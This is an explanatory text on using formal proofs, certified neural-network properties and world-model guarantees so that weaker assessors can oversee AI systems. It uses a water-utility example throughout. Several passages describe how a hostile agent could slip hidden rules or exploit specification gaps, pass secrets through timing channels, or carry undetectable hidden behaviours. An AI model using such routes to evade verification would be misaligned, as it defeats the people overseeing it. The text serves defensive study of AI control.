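The utility begins by publishing a *policy*, the property that every update must have. Here the policy is the specification "for every reading of 90 or more, the output is close". Suppose the agent then submits an update that stops filling the tank earlier when water is coming in fast:

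```
if inflow > 1 then limit = 85 else limit = 90
if reading >= limit then output = close else output = open
```

Next, a short program at the utility works through the update and lists the *proof obligations*, the statements that must be true for the update to meet the policy. Each of the two conditions can be true or false, so there are four paths through the update. The two paths that end in "close" meet the policy whatever the reading. The two that end in "open" meet it only if no reading of 90 or more can lead to them. For fast inflow, the obligation is that no number is both at least 90 and less than 85, and for slow inflow, that no number is both at least 90 and less than 90.

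The agent then writes a proof of each obligation. For fast inflow, it assumes that the reading is at least 90. Since 90 is more than 85, the reading is more than 85, so it cannot be less than 85. Every line of the proof must be an assumption or a basic fact of arithmetic, or follow from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list.

Finally, the checker checks that each line of the proof follows the rules and that the last line is the obligation on the utility's list. If both are true, the utility installs the update, which needs no further checks of this property while it runs.

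The utility derives the obligations from the same file it will install, so the agent can't prove one program safe and submit another. If the agent changed 85 to 95 after writing its proof, it would have to prove that no number is both at least 90 and less than 95. That is false for 92, so a sound set of rules allows no proof of it.

Loops take more work, because a program with a loop can have too many paths to list. The agent has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and end of every pass through the loop. Suppose the tank has five sensors and the update loops through them to find the highest reading. The invariant is that the highest value so far is at least as great as every reading examined so far. The agent proves that this holds before the first pass and that each pass preserves it. The final value is then at least as great as all five readings, so the valve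 closes if any sensor reads 90 or more. The agent can use any method to find the invariant, because a wrong one fails the check.

Unlike tests, the proof covers every possible sequence of sensor readings, because its obligations hold for every number the sensor could report. If the update stored past readings, the obligations would also have to hold for everything its memory could contain. The agent therefore could not hide a rule that keeps the valve open after one rare sequence.

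### Useless programs that pass

A program that always outputs "close" meets the policy, and its proof is trivial. It would also leave the town without water.

A program that freezes at every reading of 90 or more could be worse, because the valve stays open while the tank overflows. Freezing would still satisfy a policy that only restricts the program's outputs. Computer scientists call a program *partially correct* if every output it gives is right, and *totally correct* if it also always gives one. The utility needs total correctness and a time limit, because an answer that arrives an hour late doesn't help.

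The utility could add a second rule that the output is open for every reading of 20 or less. This excludes the program that always closes the valve, but it still allows one that, at readings from 21 to 89, opens and shuts the valve every minute until it wears out. With enough rules, the specification would fix the output for every reading, but it would then amount to a second copy of the program, and the engineer could make the same mistakes in writing it.

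The threshold of 90 must also be right. If the sensor reports only once a minute, the level can rise from just under 90 to just under 92 between readings, then gain another 10 while the valve closes. The tank could then overflow even though every proof is valid.

A proof checker automates *verification*, which shows that a system meets its specification, but not *validation*, which makes sure that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines verification by the question "did I build the system right?" and validation by the question "did I build the right system?".

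### Trusted kernels and the seL4 proof

For larger programs, engineers use proof assistants, which are software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. In Isabelle/HOL, one of the best known, only a small core called the *trusted kernel* can mark a statement as a theorem. Search tools, human users and AI systems can all propose steps, but the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the basic rules of logic. A mistake in a search tool may therefore waste time without producing a false theorem. Proof checkers have had flaws too, so it is prudent to check important proofs with a second, independently written checker.

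People describe proofs from both Dafny and Isabelle as machine-checked, but an assessor who relies on Dafny trusts much more code. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, passes its proof obligations to a program called Boogie, which passes them to a large automatic solver called Z3.

The best-known theorem about real software concerns seL4, which is a kernel in another sense, the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. A fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code *refine* an abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code does. For instance, the specification allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, or none, and the C code picks one by priority.

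Klein and colleagues put no restriction on the behaviour of programs running on top of the kernel, so the theorem covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can therefore make the kernel crash, loop forever or accept a malformed request. A weaker assessor wants this kind of guarantee because it would hold just as well for a very capable AI agent running on the machine.

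The project publishes its assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them as follows:

- The kernel's hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
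- The team has identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory behaves normally, which the proof does not force it to do.
- Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave well.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which they could.

The team knows that the last of these is false, because the model leaves out timing. An agent on the machine could in principle pass a secret to another program through the timing of its actions without contradicting the theorem. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. The team has since removed that assumption for some processors by using a tool that verifies the compiler's output.

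Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts. That is a fair answer for experts, but the abstract specification is still 4,900 lines of formal logic. An assessor can leave the 200,000 lines of proof to the checker, but has to understand the 4,900 lines to know what has been proved.

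Student projects and a conversion of the kernel to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification exposed another 144, many of them simple slips that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. The earlier use was not systematic testing, so the comparison does not show that testing in general misses nine defects in ten.

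The proof also took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. When the team later added a faster way for programs to reply to each other, which changed less than 5 per cent of the code, proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. At that rate, no human team could keep up with an agent that ships updates every week, so proof-carrying updates on this scale depend on AI systems that can write the proofs.

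### Where verified software fails

Two studies looked for faults in software that already had a proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They spent more than eight months searching for faults in the protocols that keep the copies consistent. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compiled randomly generated C programs with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, which has a proof of correctness.

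| Where the fault lay | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| The logic that the proof covered | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code, or its boundary with verified code | 11 | 6 |
| The specification or formal model | 2 | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 | None reported |
| Crashes whose location the study does not give | None | A handful |

The zeros in the top row are good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, because those systems are larger and have far more users. Yang and colleagues found errors in every other compiler's "middle end", the stage that optimizes programs, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time. Their generator did not produce programs with strings, recursion or fractional numbers, so the result doesn't show how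 CompCert handles those.

Eleven of the 16 faults in the distributed systems were at the boundary where the verified program meets the network, the disk and the operating system. Five involved communication, three involved files and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Verdi, for example, could delete its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash could lose both. Nine of the 11 faults made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no faults of this kind.

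One crash came from a function that Verdi's developers had verified. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while listing the requests that computer had missed. The theorem covered whether the list was correct, but not memory use.

For the water tank, the corresponding boundary is the code that turns the sensor's signal into a number. If a broken cable makes this code report 0, the proved controller will open the valve on a full tank. The theorem will still be true, because the reading was below 90.

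The specification faults resemble the program that always closes the valve. IronFleet's program recognized duplicate requests and carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and had not meant to promise the feature, and they added a comment saying so. In Chapar, a sample program was supposed to check that a photo existed whenever a post announced it. Instead it checked that the post was not empty, which the previous line had already established, so the check could never fail.

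The three faults in verification tools were outside the part that reasons about proofs. In IronFleet, for instance, a supporting tool could report success when the solver had crashed.

The boundary code is typically only a few hundred lines, which helps an assessor. Fonseca and colleagues built tests focused on the boundary, the specification and the tools that detect 13 of the 16 faults. They also argue that a verified component can fail only if its developers make two matching mistakes, one in the program and one in the specification or the tools that hides the first. That is rare when mistakes are accidental. An agent that looked for gaps in the specification, as it might look for a trained verifier's mistakes, would need only one mistake by the utility, so the low number of faults in these studies is weak evidence about code by a hostile author. The utility should write the boundary code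 and the specification itself, or at least keep the agent from changing them.

### Can AI write the programs and the proofs?

Tegmark and Omohundro divide proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program, and proving that the program meets the specification. In 2023 they regarded the last two as the hard ones and predicted that AI would soon overtake people at proving theorems. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5 per cent of the Metamath theorems in its test in 2020, and a system from Meta reached 82.6 per cent two years later. Writing proofs is the kind of easily checked task that Wei expects AI to master.

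The evidence on verified programs is encouraging but narrower. Lahiri (2026) surveys it in *Intent Formalization*, and his own group at Microsoft Research did much of the work. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of code for storing data, using Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Another system, AutoVerus, learned from its own filtered output and proved programs correct 3.6 times as often as GPT-4o did without examples, though this ratio doesn't show how often it succeeded. A third, 3DGen, turned the English text of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 message formats, from which a verified tool generated code for reading the messages.

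Lahiri acknowledges that most of these results concern self-contained problems, whereas real software has side effects, runs several tasks at once and depends on other software. The results also mostly measure whether a program meets a specification that is already settled. 3DGen's proof guarantees that the generated code matches the formal description, but an AI system wrote that description from a standard in English. If the system misread the standard, the code would contain the same error and still have a valid proof.

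### Turning what people want into a specification

For this reason Lahiri thinks that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code is specification. He calls the work of turning informal wishes into checkable statements *intent formalization*. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. Current models tend to pick one reading without asking, whereas writing a formal specification requires someone to choose explicitly.

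Models can draft specifications, but the drafts are often too weak. In one experiment, conditions that models wrote for the outputs of Java programs caught only one in eight of several hundred real bugs, though these included some that an established tool had missed.

People overlook weak specifications too. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and experts labelled the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The correct version also requires the result to include every shared element.

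An automatic test exposed the error. It takes an example of correct behaviour, changes the output to a wrong one and checks whether the specification rejects the change. The utility could run the same test. Its engineer might give two examples, one where the valve closes at a reading of 95 and one where it opens at 50. When the test swaps the outputs, the specification rejects "open" at 95 but accepts "close" at 50, which shows that nothing in it requires the tank to fill. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour, roughly the reverse of how the two words apply to a checker.

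This method suits a weaker assessor because the engineer only has to judge concrete cases, without reading a formula. However, it can catch only mistakes that affect the examples, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

His group's TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and asks the user which output is right. For the tank, it might ask whether the valve should close at a reading of exactly 90. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used benchmark problems. If all the candidates reflect the same misreading of the request, their outputs will match and the user will not get a question.

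Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete. They underestimate how hard this is. Their example of an easy specification is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an attacker who tricks the night operator into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the system would let the attacker in and still meet the specification. Excluding this case requires defining what it means for the right person to be using a password.

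An AI agent is even harder to specify than a program it writes. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes current agent programming as implicit, probabilistic and "only partially specified". It proposes formal models of agents and logics for stating their properties, with some conditions written in natural language. Such conditions would make agents easier to inspect, but someone or something has to interpret them, and a trusted kernel can't confirm that the interpretation is correct.

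### Distilling what a network has learned

Neural networks can do many things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as translating between languages. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using networks to discover algorithms, then running ordinary code instead of the networks. Other AI systems would work out how a network does its task, rewrite the method as code and prove that the code meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks look too messy to verify.

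For the water utility, a network might learn from years of data when to fill the tank to use cheap electricity. A distilled version might be a table of hours, seasons and target levels, with a rule that closes the valve at 90. The proof would cover only the table and the rule. The proposal's most attractive feature is that nobody would have to prove that they match the network, because a poor match would raise the electricity bill without affecting the claim about the valve.

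It is much less clear that the approach would work for a general-purpose system. A method for translation or conversation may have no short description, in which case the distilled code would be as hard to understand as the network. With a proof, the assessor could rely on code it doesn't understand, but a proof needs a specification, and nobody has one for a good translation or an honest message.

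For the valve, the utility can more simply leave the network as it is and add two lines of ordinary code after it. The code outputs "close" if the reading is 90 or more and otherwise passes on the network's output. The proof needs no facts about the network. This works because the network can affect the valve only through one output, and the specification covers that output.

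## Certifying a neural network itself

Those two lines work because a simple rule separates safe valve commands from dangerous ones. Suppose instead that the utility has drained a tank for repairs, and a network classifies a photograph as "clear" or "occupied" before the tank is refilled. No rule can determine from the word "clear" whether somebody is still inside. A person could check the photograph, but that would verify only one output. To rely on the network without such checks, the utility needs a claim about the network itself.

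Researchers can now certify a few claims about neural networks: which network produced an answer, whether small changes to an input can alter the answer, whether a machine the network steers will stay under control, and how often the network is right on average.

### Which network produced the answer

If the utility rents a model over the internet, the provider could swap in a cheaper one, or an intruder could alter the replies. Tests of the advertised model would then give no evidence about the replies staff receive. A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic argument that rules this out. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives a general form, in which the provider proves that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, x is the prompt, r is a random seed the provider did not choose, and W is the network's weights, the numbers set by training.

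The provider first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, which commits it to one network. The provider also needs a version of the network that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary inference uses rounded fractions, and the results vary slightly with the order in which the processor adds them, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. The proof uses sum-check, with lookup tables for steps such as rounding. Solberg calculates modulo a prime of about 2<sup>31</sup>, and some totals inside a large model reach 2<sup>30</sup>. If a total could exceed the prime, a cheating provider could change it by a multiple of the prime without being detected, so the proof must also show that every such total stays within bounds.

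*DiFR* (2025) called the cryptographic systems of its time impractical for production. In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) report FlashProve's figures, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for a system that runs on ordinary processors. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word. The systems ran on different hardware, so only the large differences between them are informative.

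| System | Network | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose compiler, 2025 | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| DeepProve, 2026, on 32 processor threads | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Infobae |
| FlashProve, 2026, on one GPU | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 1 second for about 110 tokens | Help Net Security |
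| Sable, 2026, on one GPU | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |

FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. Checking takes far less computation. The assessor can confirm a FlashProve proof in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights. The provider also doesn't have to prove every reply. If an auditor picks one reply in 1,000 after the provider has sent it, proving adds only 4 to 9 per cent to the computing time of running the model. As with the contract clauses, 459 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing a provider that cheats on 1 per cent of replies, provided that the auditor treats a missing proof as cheating.

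The whole-number version behaves differently from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and scores 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2 for the original. The provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version, and safety testers have to test it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to cover the model as providers run it, by checking random samples of the computation and allowing for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass.

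The strict systems have gaps too. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that a truncated reply passes as a shorter reply. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, and verified software tends to fail at such boundaries. Sable's proofs don't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model.

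A proof of inference rules out substitution and tampering, but it is equally valid if the network wrongly reports "clear" while a worker is in the tank. In a safety case, it links other evidence, such as test results, to the network that is actually running. Of the certificates in this section, it is the closest to working for frontier language models, although FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens of text at a time, much less than most real conversations.

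### How far an input can move before the answer changes

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to certify that this won't happen for any copy within a certain distance of a given photograph.

Their method, *randomized smoothing*, turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify a photograph x, g adds random noise to every pixel, runs f on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f answers "clear" for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The aim is to find how large an alteration δ to x can be before g might stop answering "clear". Its size, |δ|, is the square root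 of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Altering x by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Since the assessor knows nothing about f except p, the proof considers the worst f that fits p, the one that loses the most "clear" answers in the shift. The shift makes a copy less likely the further back it lies, in the direction opposite to δ. The worst f therefore answers "clear" for copies behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and "occupied" for those in front of it. Only the distance along δ matters, so the problem is one-dimensional.

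Before the shift, distances along δ follow a bell curve centred on 0. The worst f outputs "clear" with probability p if its boundary is at σz, where z = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. After the shift, the curve is centred on |δ|, so the boundary is z − |δ|/σ standard deviations above the centre. If this number is positive, more than half the copies still lie behind the boundary. The smoothed classifier therefore still outputs "clear" for every alteration smaller than the *certified radius*, R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p).

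With noise of 0.5 and p = 0.9, z is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An alteration of size 0.5 leaves at least 61 per cent of the copies labelled "clear", but one of size 0.7 could leave only 45 per cent. Knowing p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because f might be the worst case. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)), where p<sub>A</sub> is a lower bound for the top class and p<sub>B</sub> an upper bound for every other class.

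Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the utility has to estimate a lower bound by sampling. If f outputs "clear" for all 66 noisy copies, the utility can take 0.9 as the lower bound with 99.9 per cent confidence, because if p were below 0.9, this would happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. The radius grows slowly with more sampling, and would reach only about 1.9 even if f output "clear" for all of 100,000 copies.

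If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 5 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. The method assumes nothing about f, so it works on networks of any size. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier kept the right answer for 49 per cent of the photographs under every alteration up to size 0.5. For alterations up to size 3, the figure was 12 per cent.

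The certificate rules out mistakes caused by small changes to the image, whether from an attacker or from camera noise. It doesn't rule out a mistake about a worker lying under a tarpaulin, because it shows only that small changes won't alter the answer, which may have been wrong to begin with. The method helps even less with a language model, because someone who wants a harmful answer can reword the whole request, which changes many tokens and may leave the meaning the same.

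### Bounds that cover every input in a region

Neural-network verifiers analyse a network's arithmetic, so their results have no sampling error. Many rely on *bound propagation*, which takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value inside the network.

Suppose a tiny network sets a pump's speed from one input x between −1 and 1. Its two hidden units compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is a + b. The utility wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the claim because a and b can't both be 1. The verifier therefore splits the inputs at 0. If x ≥ 0, b is 0 and the output is at most 1, and if x ≤ 0, a is 0 and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the claim is proved.

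Computer scientists call this splitting *branch and bound*. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative may need a split, so 50 such units could need as many as 2<sup>50</sup> cases. The tool α,β-CROWN reduces the number by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers and adjusting the slopes to tighten them. It also works through many cases at once on a GPU.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the latest contest between these tools. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. The test networks ranged from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier. The largest network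 in the benchmark for vision transformers, which are related in design to language models, had only 76,000. A network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any tool proved much about it. A typical task is to show that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one.

A weaker assessor also needs a way to check the verifier. When a tool reports that a property fails, it must supply an input that violates the property, and the organizers run the network on that input. When a tool reports that a property holds, the rules don't require a certificate, and the organizers can fault the report only if another tool finds a valid violation. Vibecheck's developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Relying on its reports that a property holds means trusting a large AI-written program, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro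 would let AI write everything except the checker.

When the tool is right, its result rules out every violation in the region, including rare ones that testing would miss. Certifying a frontier language model would be much harder than certifying the largest contest network, VGGNet16, because Llama 4 Maverick has about 2,900 times as many parameters. More importantly, "the speed is at most 1.5" is an inequality about the output, and nobody has such an inequality for "the message does not mislead the operator".

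### Controllers that return to their target

A neural network that controls a machine can cause harm through a sequence of commands that each look fine alone. Control engineers rule out some of these harms with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the machine moves.

For example, suppose a magnet holds an iron ball at a set height, and x is the ball's distance from that height, positive above it and negative below. In a simplified model, the ball drifts away at speed x if nothing acts on it. A controller with a single neuron pushes it back at speed 3 tanh(x), where tanh is a curve that rises through 0 and levels off at 1. The ball's velocity is then x − 3 tanh(x). If the Lyapunov function is V = x<sup>2</sup>, the chain rule gives its rate of change as 2x(x − 3 tanh(x)).

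At x = 1 this rate is about −2.6, so the ball moves back towards its target. At x = 4 it is about +8, and the ball escapes because the controller can't push back faster than 3. The two speeds balance at about x = 2.98. The ratio of tanh(x) to x falls as x grows, so at every smaller distance the controller pushes the ball back faster than it drifts away. By symmetry, the same is true below the target. A ball that starts less than 2.98 from its target therefore returns to it. Engineers call this range the *region of attraction*.

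Finding a Lyapunov function is difficult for real machines, which have several variables, so researchers train a second network, called a *neural certificate*, to act as V. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that training uses only samples, so a verifier must confirm that V meets the conditions throughout the region. Training is the untrusted prover here, and it doesn't matter how it found V.

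*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a real version of the iron ball. The automatic solver dReal confirmed the conditions over a region of states, and a separate calculation covered the area right next to the target. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) verified controllers for a pendulum and for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The problems are still small. In the 2026 contest, the network in the Lyapunov benchmark had 275 parameters and six inputs, and the networks in a related benchmark had at most about 4,000 parameters.

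Such a certificate rules out loss of control over the machine if the equations describe the machine correctly. The method doesn't carry over to a frontier language model, because no equations describe how a night operator will react to the model's messages, and a conversation has no target state to return to.

### Proving how often a network is right

Sometimes an assessor only needs to know how often a network gives the right answer. Running it on every possible input would give the exact figure, but that would make a very long proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. They worked with very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to find the largest number in a list.

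If there are 64 possible numbers and each list has four, there are about 16.8 million lists to run. Suppose interpretability research shows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it. A proof can then check, for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention, and check the copying separately. This proof is much shorter, but it must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, so Gross and colleagues suggest using the tightness of the bound to measure how faithful an explanation is.

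The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no pattern. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 100 unexplained terms can each add or subtract up to 0.2. If these terms vary independently, their total will almost never exceed 4, and the network will be right nearly every time. But a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the terms subtract 20 points, so it can't guarantee that the network is ever right. To do better, the proof has to examine how the terms combine, which makes it longer. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one about typical cases, but this would no longer be a proof.

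*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method mainly as a way of judging explanations. By 2026 it was also possible to certify an average for much larger networks by proving which answers the network gave to a random sample of questions. Someone would have to mark the answers, but nobody would have to understand the network. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 6.4 cents, so 10,000 such proofs would cost about $640. If all 10,000 answers were right, an assessor could be 99.9 per cent confident that the error rate on questions of that kind was below about 0.07 per cent.

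A certified average error rate rules out frequent errors on a known kind of input. It gives little protection against rare disasters, since a rate of 0.07 per cent still allows 700 wrong answers in a million. It also doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses.

### Claims that nothing is hidden

The utility might also want a certificate that the network has no hidden behaviour, such as a harmful response that only a rare input would set off. Cryptographic results show that a model can have harmful properties that no inspector with limited computing power could detect.

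This limits what a developer can conclude from inspecting a model and finding nothing. Inspection may well find ordinary flaws and careless sabotage, and the results don't show that any particular model has a hidden behaviour. But if a harmful property is undetectable, models with and without it look the same to the inspector, so a clean report isn't evidence that the property is absent. A clean report is weakest as evidence when someone with the skill and motive to hide something controlled the training. A safety case then needs evidence about who trained the model and what they could have changed.

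The limit is consistent with what verifiers can prove. If a sound verifier proves that a network's output stays below 1.5 for every input in a region, no hidden behaviour can push the output to 1.5 or above in that region. If a network has violations that nobody can detect, the verifier will either fail to find a proof or run out of time. An assessor can choose to accept only networks that come with a completed proof, as the utility accepts only updates with valid certificates. At present this means using small networks for narrowly defined jobs.

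Claims about checked outputs hold no matter how much a network conceals. The utility can't claim that the network controlling the valve would never try to keep it open, but it can claim that trying would have no effect once the reading reaches 90, because of the two added lines. The utility has no such check for the word "clear", but it can require every worker to put a personal padlock on the inlet valve before entering the tank. The valve then stays shut until the last worker has come out, whatever the network reports.

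## Guarantees that hold relative to a world model

The theorem about the two added lines proves only that the program outputs "close" at every reading of 90 or more. To conclude that the tank will not overflow, an assessor also has to know how fast water comes in, how long the valve takes to close and whether the reading matches the water level. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. With one, an assessor can prove claims about outcomes as well as outputs.

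*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general approach to AI safety based on guarantees that hold relative to a world model. It calls an AI system *guaranteed safe* if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes which effects are acceptable and should reflect how much risk society is willing to take, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should allow for more possibilities than will actually occur. The verifier establishes that the AI system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

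The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. A proved upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts. The definition even admits an estimate that is certain to approach the right answer as the computer does more work, but an assessor who stops after a week may not know how far off the estimate still is. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want at least a known limit on what the search has not yet covered. They grade each component on a scale, and some of the grades are:

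| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A causal model that human experts have audited in full | A model with a proof that it simplifies the laws of physics soundly |
| Specification | The general impressions of human judges | A hand-written rule for one limited property | Everything people want, in every context |
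| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

The approach appeals to a weaker assessor because nobody has to understand how the AI system works or how its developers trained it.

### The tank with a sensor that reads low

For the water tank, the specification is that the level never exceeds 100 cubic metres. The world model consists of four statements:

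- Water enters only through the inlet, at no more than 2 cubic metres a minute.
- The valve is fully closed within 5 minutes of the command.
- The sensor's reading always equals the level.
- The controller sees the reading at every moment.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the utility's original safety case. When the reading reaches 90, the third statement implies that the level is 90, and the first two imply that at most 10 more cubic metres can enter. The level therefore never exceeds 100.

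If the sensor reads 3 cubic metres too low, the reading reaches 90 when the level is 93. Another 10 cubic metres then enter, which would bring the level to 103, so the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, and a checker would still accept it. It establishes that any tank matching the four statements stays within its limit, but this tank doesn't match the third statement.

The utility can repair the model by weakening the third statement to "the reading is within 3 of the level." The proof then has to work for every error up to 3 in either direction. Computer scientists call this kind of model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. If the controller closes the valve at a reading of 87, the level is at most 90 at that moment and at most 100 by the time the valve is shut.

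Someone still has to justify the margin of 3 for sensor error. The manufacturer's data sheet may give that figure, and calibration records may support it, but silt on the sensor could produce a larger error next year. A technician who lowered every reading by 10 on the agent's advice would exceed the margin at once. The other numbers need support too. If a worn valve took 7 minutes to close, the level could reach 87 + 3 + 14 = 104.

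A larger margin makes the model more likely to be right but the tank less useful. Each cubic metre of allowed error lowers the closing point by the same amount, so a utility that allowed for errors of up to 90 cubic metres would never let any water into the tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong in each step, a system that is safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. Suppose the utility puts ε at one in a million per minute. The guarantee is then about 99.95 per cent for an eight-hour shift (480 minutes), but about 59 per cent for a year (525,600 minutes). To guarantee 99.9 per cent for a year, ε would have to be about two in a billion. The utility has to establish that figure separately, and if it relied on testing alone, it would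 need about 3,000 years of operation without a model error to be 95 per cent confident of it.

### The gatekeeper

The framework can be put into practice by requiring the verifier's approval before anything the AI system proposes takes effect. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) called this a *gatekeeper*. It set out a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of ambitious research. Frontier models would help people write the world model and the specification. Other copies of these models would search for proofs and attach them as certificates, and further training would produce a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would check the certificates.

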